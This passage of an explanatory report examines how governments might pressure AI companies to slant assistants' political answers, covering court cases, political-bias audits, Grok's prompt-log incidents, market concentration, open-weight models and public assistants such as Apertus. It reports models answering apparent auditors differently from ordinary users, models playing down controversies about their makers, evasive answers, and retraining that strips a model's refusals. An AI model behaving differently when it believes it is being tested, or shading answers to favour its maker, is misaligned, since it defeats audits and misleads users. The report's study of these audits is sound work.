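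Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The designation has been in force since March, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend it, weighing military needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

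### What carries over to political answers

Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic said about its restrictions. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that the ruling left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. A company that quietly refused to change its hospital answers could not claim that the government was punishing it for public criticism, so it would have to argue that the answers are speech. That should be easier to argue for answers than for terms of use, since answers at least consist of words.

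The Washington ruling suggests that officials could get around the First Amendment by writing a demand about political answers into a contract, waiting for the company to refuse, and describing the punishment as a commercial disagreement. A 2013 Supreme Court decision limits this tactic. The Court ruled that Congress could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS abroad. The government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what the recipient says elsewhere. By that reasoning, an agency could set rules for how its own copy of an assistant answers, but not for the version everyone else uses.

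The appeals court's reading of "supply chain risk" could matter even more. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Every developer shapes its model in post-training, so every developer could qualify. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive sabotage. In excerpts published in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), she compared the majority's definition to the way someone "manipulates" a doorknob. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

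Together, though, the two courts have greatly reduced what a company stands to lose by refusing. They have so far blocked the ban on all business with contractors and allowed one limited to the Pentagon's supply chain. The company in the earlier example, which earns $20 billion a year, would therefore risk roughly $1.4 billion instead of $8.4 billion. Even so, the law professor Simona Grossi said in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) that other firms might avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the next target.

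### NPR's victory

NPR had much better evidence of motive, because the president's order to stop funding NPR and PBS cited their alleged bias. NPR and three Colorado stations sued in May 2025, and on 31 March 2026 Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the order violated the First Amendment. According to the ruling, as quoted in Mediaite's *Federal Judge Smacks Down Trump’s Executive Order Defunding NPR and PBS*, the order's message was that the two networks "need not apply for any federal benefit" because the president disapproved of their coverage.

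Moss permanently barred federal agencies from carrying out the order. Under the decision, the government may not withhold money from a broadcaster to punish its views, even though it has no duty to fund the broadcaster. The same should hold for other benefits that nobody has a right to receive, such as an AI company's research grant or export support.

NPR recovered little in practice. Congress had already withdrawn the money for public broadcasting, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the ruling does not affect that decision. The part of the case about the Corporation for Public Broadcasting was moot because the corporation had voted to dissolve, according to TheWrap's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Executive Order Defunding NPR, PBS*. Courts seldom strike down an otherwise valid law because of legislators' private motives, so a government with a majority in Congress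 can often do by statute what the president may not do by order. Voice of America's employees also won in court, but most of its language services stayed off the air.

### Article 10

Forty-six European countries have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Article 10 protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". A government may interfere with this freedom only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as public safety or protecting reputations, and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints after national courts have dealt with them.

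For assistants, Article 10 has three advantages over American law. Its text protects receiving information as well as imparting it, so less depends on whether a machine's output counts as speech. A secret threat should also fail the first test, because no law provides for it, although someone still has to prove that the threat was made. Finally, users can sometimes sue. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), three law academics who used YouTube in their work successfully challenged a Turkish order blocking the whole site. Under *Murthy*, American users would probably find it harder to get a hearing over informal pressure, though a formal block like Turkey's would be much easier to challenge than a private phone call.

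Article 10 can also require a government to act. In *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009), journalists at the public broadcaster described years of censorship in favour of the governing party. The Strasbourg court found that Moldova had violated Article 10, partly because its laws did not protect the broadcaster well enough from political control. The First Amendment imposes no such duty. A European country that set up a public AI assistant without an independent board might face a claim, though the court developed this duty for broadcasting and may not extend it.

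But Article 10 gives governments more room than the First Amendment does to regulate political balance. *Moody* held that correcting the mix of private opinion is not the government's job, which is the main obstacle to the FTC's proposal on political steering. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), by contrast, the Strasbourg court found no violation when Moldova revoked the licence of a television channel that favoured the Communist opposition and repeatedly broke rules on balanced news. The court accepted that the regulator was independent and had tried milder penalties first. A neutrality rule for assistants could survive on the same grounds, but a regulator like Hungary's Media Council could easily use it to punish the one assistant that cited the auditor.

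The European Court of Human Rights is also slow. Turkey blocked YouTube from 2008 to 2010, and the court ruled on the block five years after it ended. The court can award compensation, but it cannot strike down a law or reopen a channel, and it relies on governments to carry out its rulings. Russia left its jurisdiction in 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine.

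### When the government controls the courts

Legal protections depend on judges who can rule against the government. In Peru, Montesinos paid judges monthly bribes. Even honest judges may not help if the legislature has changed the law, as when a Hungarian court accepted that the government could exempt the KESMA merger from review.

A foreign company still has some protection from courts in its home country. Since 2010, American law has barred US courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. A Turkish politician who won such a judgment against an AI company could therefore collect only from the company's assets in Turkey or in a third country willing to enforce it. The fewer assets and staff a company has in a country, the less that country's government can seize.

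Local staff are the greater weakness. In September 2021 Russian officials wanted Apple and Google to remove an app that told voters which candidates had the best chance of beating the governing party. They reportedly threatened to prosecute named employees in Russia, and both companies removed the app on the first day of voting. No American court could have protected those employees. A company that wants to be able to refuse a demand has to decide whom it employs in such a country before one arrives. Turkey's requirement that companies have a local representative is so effective because it limits that choice.

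A company can also leave the country. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. That ended Google's part in the censorship, but most people in mainland China kept using search engines run by domestic companies that obeyed the censors. An AI company that withdraws protects its answers in other countries from that government's demands, but people in the country it leaves will have to get answers on subjects such as hospital waits from the companies that agreed to stay.

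## Audits and public disclosure

A court can help only if somebody can show that an assistant's answers changed and that an official caused the change. Outsiders can often show the change by testing the assistant regularly, but to find the cause they usually need the company's records or help from an employee.

### Three standards of neutrality

Measuring slant requires a standard for an unslanted answer. Researchers use at least three: balance between the sides, accuracy, and equal treatment of matched requests. They would judge an answer to the voter's question about whether the government has kept its promise to cut hospital waiting times differently under each standard.

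Under a balance standard, a good answer gives each side a fair hearing, for example with one paragraph on the auditor's finding that waits grew and another on the ministry's objections to the auditor's method. Under an accuracy standard, the answer should begin by telling the voter that the government hasn't kept its promise, and the two-paragraph version fails if it suggests that nobody knows. Under an equal treatment standard, if one user wants an essay arguing that the government kept its promise and another wants the opposite, the assistant should help both equally well. But the evidence favours one side, so the assistant can make the essays equally convincing only by playing down the auditor's figures in one of them.

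The standard an auditor applies depends on whether the question has a settled answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, treated a middling answer as neutral on abortion but set the scientific consensus as the target on climate change. A government may have an interest in making a settled question seem open. A health ministry, for example, would prefer auditors to treat the length of its waiting times as a matter of opinion, so that a middling answer counted as neutral.

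An auditor looking for government influence can avoid part of this conflict by asking the assistant about matching facts instead of matching opinions. For example, waiting times might have grown by the same amount in two regions, one under the governing party and the other under the opposition. If the assistant says plainly that waits grew in the opposition's region but describes a dispute among experts in the governing party's region, it fails on both accuracy and equal treatment. The auditor can reach that finding without deciding what balance requires.

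### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from liberal and emotional to neutral to conservative and emotional. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which averaged 0.138.

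OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. This is less reassuring than it looks, because most people don't use ChatGPT to discuss politics. If one answer in 200 is about politics, 0.01% of all answers is 2% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether models treat opposing political sides equally. Its 1,350 pairs of prompts ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, for example with each American party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic separately counted how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. The highest rate was 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1, so a model can evidently score well on equal treatment while giving both sides one-sided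 answers.

Each company chose the questions, defined bias and used its own model as the main grader. This is risky because *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some companies' models play down controversies about the company that made them. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The two models differed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Auditors of political steering have to catch this kind of polite evasion, which Liu and colleagues found in many of the Chinese models' answers.

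Anthropic's ranking also doesn't separate the effect of each model from the effect of its system prompt. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without them, and it acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result. But it published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test.

### What independent tests found

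In May 2026, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 3,135 questions about politics and current events. AI judges assessed the answers using standards that senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write.

| Model | Answers that passed for neutrality | Answers with no false claim | Lean of answers that failed for neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
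| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each one left |

A single combined score would hide the difference between a model's accuracy and its neutrality. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but came third for neutrality, while Claude was nearly the most neutral but made a false claim in about 41% of its answers. Length explains some of the accuracy gap, since Claude made 17 checkable claims per answer and GPT-5.5 made 14, but Claude's claims were also false about five times as often.

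The judge that checked facts ran partly on GPT-5.5, which itself ranked first on facts. The full neutrality rules are proprietary, so outsiders can't see exactly where the experts drew the lines, and Wilde and colleagues concede that reasonable people could draw them elsewhere. The experts agreed fairly well about neutrality (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about whether a claim was false (0.39). They often differed over how strictly to read phrases such as "most states".

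Averages can also hide differences in how an assistant treats users. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, randomly assigning the politics that the user revealed before asking the question. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, but its answers shifted towards the user's side. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), they averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives.

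The same scripts detected a change in Grok. In February 2026, Grok 3 seldom took a position on abortion, and when it did, it sided with the user, whether liberal or conservative. By July, Grok 4.3 still sided with conservatives but no longer sided with liberals. This change is barely visible in the average scores, which are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 if refusals count as 5. Timoneda did not plan this comparison and cannot tell whether xAI intended the shift. Nobody can repeat the February test, because Grok 3 is no longer available. Auditors therefore need to collect and keep answers before they have reason to suspect a change.

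Models may also answer an auditor differently from an ordinary user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When asked to describe the person behind the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. Standard audits may therefore partly measure how models answer auditors. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages, found that language and wording also affect the results, so one run of one questionnaire is weak evidence.

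### How many questions an audit needs

Because chance affects a model's choice of words, an auditor needs enough answers to distinguish a real change from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting a change that is real, which they call 80% power. If the refusal rate goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of prompts needed in each group is roughly

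*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. Detecting a rise from 14% to 34%, the gap the Oversight Board found between permissive and restrictive places, takes about 70 prompts per group, while detecting a rise from 14% to 17% takes about 2,300. The first gap is less than seven times as large as the second, but the formula squares the gap, so the auditor needs more than thirty times as many prompts to detect the smaller one.

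Choosing the right subject to test is harder than sending enough prompts, since software can send 2,300 in an afternoon. Suppose a company makes its assistant refuse 34% of questions about hospital waits instead of 14%, and changes nothing else. If those questions make up 1% of a general test, the overall refusal rate rises only from 14.0% to 14.2%. Detecting the change would take about 475,000 prompts per group in a general test, but only 70 if every prompt were about hospital waits.

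An auditor who doesn't know which of the hundred topics to suspect could test them all separately, but would then get about five false alarms even if nothing had changed. Lowering the false-alarm risk for each topic from 5% to 0.05% solves this. It increases the number of prompts needed to roughly 160 per topic, or 16,000 for each version of the model, which is still feasible.

The prompts also have to differ from one another, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. The Oversight Board asked each question five times. If the correlation between those answers is 0.8, the five contain about as much information as 1.2 independent answers. The board also had only ten places to compare. It estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with an uncertainty range of 2.75 to 27.

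### What outside tests miss

The Oversight Board accessed the models through cloud services, with the services' extra safety filters switched off. That made sense for a study of the models themselves, but it left out the system prompts, filters and search results of the apps people use, which are the parts companies can change fastest. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search.

A company could also run one version of its assistant in Turkey and another everywhere else. To detect this, auditors need ordinary accounts in Turkey. Ideally, volunteers there would also share the answers they receive, because an assistant may adapt its answers to a user's earlier chats. Volunteers will be hardest to find where asking political questions is dangerous.

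Asking an assistant why it refused doesn't help, as the Oversight Board's results showed. A model generates its explanation as it does any other text, by predicting likely words, without access to any record of its own training. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes a user who asked the model for its system prompt and didn't get it. When the user asked whether the prompt contained an order to keep it secret, the model answered yes. Willison later added that the cause might have been a display error.

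### Reports of government demands

If testing shows that an assistant's answers about hospitals changed in March, a published record of government demands could show that the health ministry had written to the company in February.

Google, Meta and X publish information of this kind about search results or posts. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to count requests that cite a national law separately from those that allege a breach of Meta's own rules. The distinction matters because an official can report a post under the company's rules without a law or a court, which makes such reports a convenient form of informal pressure. Since 2024 Meta has also told users when it removed their post because of a government request.

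In July 2026 the board made similar recommendations to AI companies. It said they should disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to after release, and publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law. They should tell users when a legal restriction, a company rule or government pressure has shaped an answer, and name the country. The board also recommended that companies check whether restrictive laws have unintentionally influenced their models, and inform the businesses and governments that build products on those models. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* adds a call for continuous assessment by independent experts.

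Counts of government requests would reveal less about AI assistants than about search engines, because a single request to an AI company could alter millions of answers, while a demand to remove a link affects only that link. AI companies would also have to publish what the official asked for and on which subjects the answers changed. Notifying users is harder too, because a company can easily attach a notice to a blocked answer but may not know which answers a change in training has affected.

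The Global Network Initiative offers a procedure for handling government demands. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Member companies promise to ask governments for written demands that give the legal basis and name the responsible official, to interpret them narrowly, and to consider challenging improper ones in court. Independent assessors periodically review how well the companies keep these promises. An official who would rather make a demand by phone might drop it when asked for a signed letter. The main weakness is secret orders. The digital rights group EFF left the initiative in 2013 because member companies could not speak freely about American surveillance.

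### Grok and the public log of prompts

America.gov had no dated public log of its chatbot's system prompts. xAI's experience with Grok shows why such a log is valuable and how it can fail.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They found the instruction because Grok would repeat its prompt on request. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

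Grok's "white genocide" replies began after someone changed its prompt again on 14 May. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person responsible bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to tighten its checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

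In July 2025 xAI admitted that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said. Using xAI's public log of Grok's prompts, Willison (2025) identified the line added in response, which told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. But the log was incomplete. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that same month, xAI partly blamed a sentence about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, and Willison found that this sentence had never appeared in the log. Employees were apparently updating it by hand.

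An automatic log of prompts would be more reliable. Whenever the company started using a new prompt, its software would publish the text or, if the text was sensitive, a digital fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. If the company later showed the prompt to a court, the court could recompute the code and check that it matched the published one. Someone with access to the company's servers would still have to confirm that the logged prompt was the one in use. And an official who knows that prompts are public can ask the company to change the assistant's behavior through post-training instead, which leaves no prompt text for outsiders to read.

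### Employees who speak up

Changes to post-training have witnesses, because engineers and raters have to carry them out. Leaked recordings exposed Montesinos's bribes and the instructions to Hungary's public broadcaster. An AI company's employees could likewise explain a shift in an assistant's behavior that outsiders had only measured.

Employees who disclose government interference need protection from their employer. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after a public outcry and later published its policy on raising concerns. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, listed that policy as fully public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not published theirs by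 mid-2025. Legal protection is limited. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it probably wouldn't cover an engineer who revealed that a ministry had softened an assistant's answers about hospitals.

Companies also differ in whether they publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing both its prompts and its behaviour documents. A year earlier, the institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google disclosed no system prompts for their leading models. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reported that the industry was withholding key information.

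| Practice | Who does it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing tests of political bias | OpenAI, Anthropic | Each company mainly grades itself |
| Publishing system prompts | Anthropic, xAI | OpenAI and Google published none as of July 2025, and xAI's log was incomplete |
| Reporting government demands | Google, Meta and X, for search results or posts | The Oversight Board named no company that does this for a model's answers |
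| Publishing a whistleblowing policy | OpenAI, as of July 2025 | Figures on how many employees report concerns and what happens to them |

### Audits as a lever for governments

A government that can't order a company to change its model's answers may still be able to design a test that those answers fail. American agencies already have contractual rights to test the models they buy for ideological content. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests under similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) connected OpenAI's results to Trump's order on "woke AI", which had left companies unsure how to comply. Fortune (2025), reporting on Anthropic's test, said complaints about bias had become a business risk for the industry. Neither report shows that the pressure changed a model's answers, but a company that expects a test has a reason to train its model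 to pass.

An official who controls the test can influence the result in many ways. For example, a health ministry that insists on balance can mark an accurate answer about hospital waits as biased, ask only questions likely to reveal slant against the government, or choose who the simulated user is. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, changing the simulated user was enough to move all six models from closer to Democrats to closer to Republicans.

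This is a strong objection to official audits that carry penalties. It is much weaker if several unconnected organisations with different funders run the tests and publish their questions, answers and grading rules. A ministry may then dispute a result, but its critics can rerun the test with the parties reversed. The main drawback of publishing the questions is that companies can train their models on them. Wilde and colleagues replace about 500 of theirs every month, and auditors could likewise keep new questions secret until the test is over. Auditors should also report which answers changed and whom the change favoured. They should not certify any model as neutral, because a government could require a certificate for its contracts and then pressure whoever issues it.

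## Competition, open models and publicly owned assistants

Competition could help even after a government has captured one company. If that company's assistant leaves out an auditor's report on hospital waits, people can ask another assistant. This works only if the other assistants are beyond that government's control and people have a reason to try them.

### A market of two and a half companies

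In October 2026 ChatGPT received 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. This market scores about 4,000. In their 2023 guidelines, the American competition authorities classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

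Assistants' market shares can change quickly. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT falling from about 76% of visits in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026, while Gemini rose from under 9% to more than a quarter. Estimates for smaller assistants vary widely. Early in 2026, Fortune (2026) cited app data showing Grok with 15.2% of the market, but The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* cited another firm's data showing it below 5% in May.

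Smaller assistants also reach few people who don't already use a large one. In 37 countries, people who visit other chatbot websites almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude too, according to the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*.

Suppose a government has a 30% chance of getting any one of the three leading companies to slant its assistant's answers. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all three give in is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the chance that at least one gives in is about 66%, and if OpenAI is among them, about half the market gets slanted answers. If the other two companies always follow the first, the chance that all three give in rises to 30%, so having three suppliers is no safer than having one.

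The real companies are probably somewhere in between. All three are American and need permits and export licences from the same government, but they don't always act alike. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within days.

### Why users stay

Opening an account with another assistant takes a few minutes and is usually free. Leaving the old one is a little harder, because it may hold years of conversations and a record of the user's preferences. Some people don't choose their assistant, because their employer pays for one or their phone comes with one. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* points out that several of OpenAI's competitors can offer their assistants through search engines, operating systems or office software they own.

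Users leave when they learn of something they object to. On 28 February 2026, after news of OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads the same day. The damage to OpenAI seems to have been limited, since ChatGPT had a slightly larger share of web visits in October than in May.

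Those users were reacting to a deal they had read about in the news, but users can't react to steering they don't notice. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and two million of them ask about hospital waits. If 5% of the two million learn about the auditor's report elsewhere, and a fifth of those are annoyed enough to leave, the company loses 20,000 users, or 0.02%. Competition therefore depends on audits of assistants to give users a reason to switch.

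### What open weights protect

A government has less control over an open-weight model once the developer has released it. If a health ministry persuaded the developer to soften the model's answers about hospitals in 2027, a university could keep using the copy it had downloaded in 2026. An open letter on Microsoft's website (2026) argues that wider access to AI, including open-weight models, would encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Microsoft earns money by renting out computers that run such models, but the argument about control is sound.

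Most people, however, don't have a computer that can run a large model, so they depend on a company to run it for them. That company can add its own system prompt and filters. An old copy also has no information on this year's waiting times unless it can search the web.

A released model keeps whatever its developer trained into it. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions that a company adds when it runs a model, which affect only that company's service, from restrictions in the parameters, which come with every copy of the model and every product built on it. Their experiments could not separate the two, but the open-weight models they tested also refused requests more often when the requests concerned China.

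Anyone who has the parameters can try to remove such restrictions. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. This method works best on subjects that somebody has thought to check. A slanted account is also harder to correct than a refusal, because it is harder to spot.

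Retraining can remove safety rules just as easily. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a test of the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

### Chinese models in American companies

That test appears in a report that the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026, after investigating how three American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public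 learned this only when an independent developer identified it. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei. Small American phone companies bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Their report argues that models are even harder to trace than this equipment. A company can download a model, adapt it and rename it, and the resulting product behaves as the original developer trained it to, with nothing to show where it came from.

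The chairmen also objected to censorship in their first letter to Airbnb, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. The think tank CNAS (2026) believes Chinese systems follow the Communist Party's ideology more closely with each new model. The share of government framing has grown in successive Qwen models, which fits that claim, though this evidence covers only one developer.

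The committees' own evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash told them that one embedded model could take six months to replace, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that penalising them would favour closed systems at home and let other countries lead in open models.

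The Chinese state-run Global Times also defended the models. Its *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper is not neutral, but the warning about costs is plausible because the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

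A Chinese model that handles refund requests from Airbnb guests is unlikely to give them the Chinese government's view of Taiwan. The danger is greater if a company builds a general assistant or a news summary service on a Chinese model and doesn't tell its users. Even then, this would be influence rather than capture, because the Chinese government can't alter a copy that an American company has already downloaded. But a company that installs every new version also gets any changes the government has required the developer to make since the last one.

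The most useful of the report's twelve recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It would help buyers whichever government they were worried about. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists another recommendation, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. There are security reasons for such a ban, but it would also give officials another way to decide which models contractors may use, a power the Pentagon has already used against Anthropic. The chairmen and *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) both recommend better support for American open models, which would give companies an alternative to Chinese models without giving officials that power.

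### The case for a public assistant

A country could also fund its own assistant, as many fund a public service broadcaster. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for publicly funded AI for several years. The short version by Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), has five steps:

1. A few companies and rich individuals increasingly control AI, which therefore tends to reflect their interests.
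2. AI will change society so much that everyone should have access to it, as they do to roads and the post.
3. If a transparent and accountable agency runs a public model, citizens can influence decisions that companies now make alone, such as whether to train on copyrighted works.
4. Private companies would have to match or beat the public model on price, quality and ethics.
5. The government should therefore fund a public model alongside the private ones.

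Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions support the first step. The second step is less urgent while companies offer free versions of their assistants, though they could withdraw them. The fourth step depends on the public assistant's quality, because a private company can ignore a public competitor that few people want to use.

The third step matters most for capture. Schneier would have the government "dictate" the design decisions for training and deploying the model, but these are the decisions a health ministry would want to control. A public service broadcaster leaves comparable decisions to its editors. Schneier accepts that public AI needs "competent and faithful administration" and that AI can't provide it. The proposal therefore needs the protections for boards and funding that broadcasters have, and will work only as well as those protections do.

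### Apertus

Switzerland has shown that a public model is at least feasible. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS) released Apertus, an open model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. EPFL's *Apertus* explains that users can inspect every part of the model's training. Most open-weight developers, by contrast, keep their training text private. An improved version, Apertus 1.5, followed in July 2026, and the team plans regular updates, according to CSCS (2026).

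The money comes from the ETH Board, which supervises the two universities, and from partners, mainly the telephone company Swisscom (Swisscom, 2025). The Swiss government appoints the ETH Board, and the state owns just over half of Swisscom. This arrangement would probably fail the German court's test for broadcasting councils, which bars the executive from having a controlling influence over who sits on them. In practice the risk is smaller, because several parties share power in the Swiss government and the law protects the universities' autonomy.

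Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times after a year, and its community manager knew of at least 70 organisations or projects outside the team that were using it, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Others have made more than 100 modified versions. But downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, and some early users called Apertus "unusable". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents that it doesn't want to send to a commercial provider.

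Most people want a finished assistant rather than a model to download. The Public AI Inference Utility (2025), a nonprofit project that relies partly on donated computing power, offers international access to Apertus. A second service, Alpha Chat, comes from Current AI, which launched in 2025 with $400 million in pledges from the French government, foundations and companies including Google. Current AI chose Apertus after an independent comparison of open models' data origins, governance and language coverage, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Both services have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so they put little competitive pressure on OpenAI for now.

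### Would the state's own assistant be the easiest to capture?

The obvious objection to a public assistant is that a government can most easily control what it pays for. Besley and Prat's model predicts this for state-owned media without special protection. America.gov began refusing political questions during its launch event. Governments in Hungary and Poland took over public broadcasters despite their legal guarantees.

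A fully open model has one protection that those broadcasters lacked. If a Swiss minister had the auditor's reports removed from the training text of the next Apertus, anyone could compare the new text with the old, and users could keep running the earlier version. But the organisation that runs the chat service could still change the system prompt, the filters or the web search without changing the model, so it would also need to publish a log of those changes.

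The objection also doesn't account for what a public assistant adds to a market. In the worst case from the earlier example, the three private companies always act together and have a 30% chance of giving in. Suppose there is also a public assistant with a 60% chance of being captured, and that this chance doesn't depend on what the companies do. The chance that the government captures every assistant then falls from 30% to 18%, but the chance that it captures at least one rises from 30% to 72%. In reality, a government determined enough to capture one would probably try the others too, so the benefit would be smaller.

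The trade is therefore worthwhile only if people can easily stop using the public assistant. If they need it to file their taxes or claim benefits, many will also ask it about politics, and the government will gain a large audience by capturing it.

A public assistant might do the most good outside the country that funds it. Under Orbán, for example, a Hungarian voter could have asked a Swiss public assistant about Hungarian hospitals, and no Hungarian minister could have cut the assistant's budget. The BBC World Service has long helped listeners abroad in much the same way. A government can block a foreign website, but it can do little about copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The assistant would still need honest Hungarian sources.

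### AI inside the newsroom

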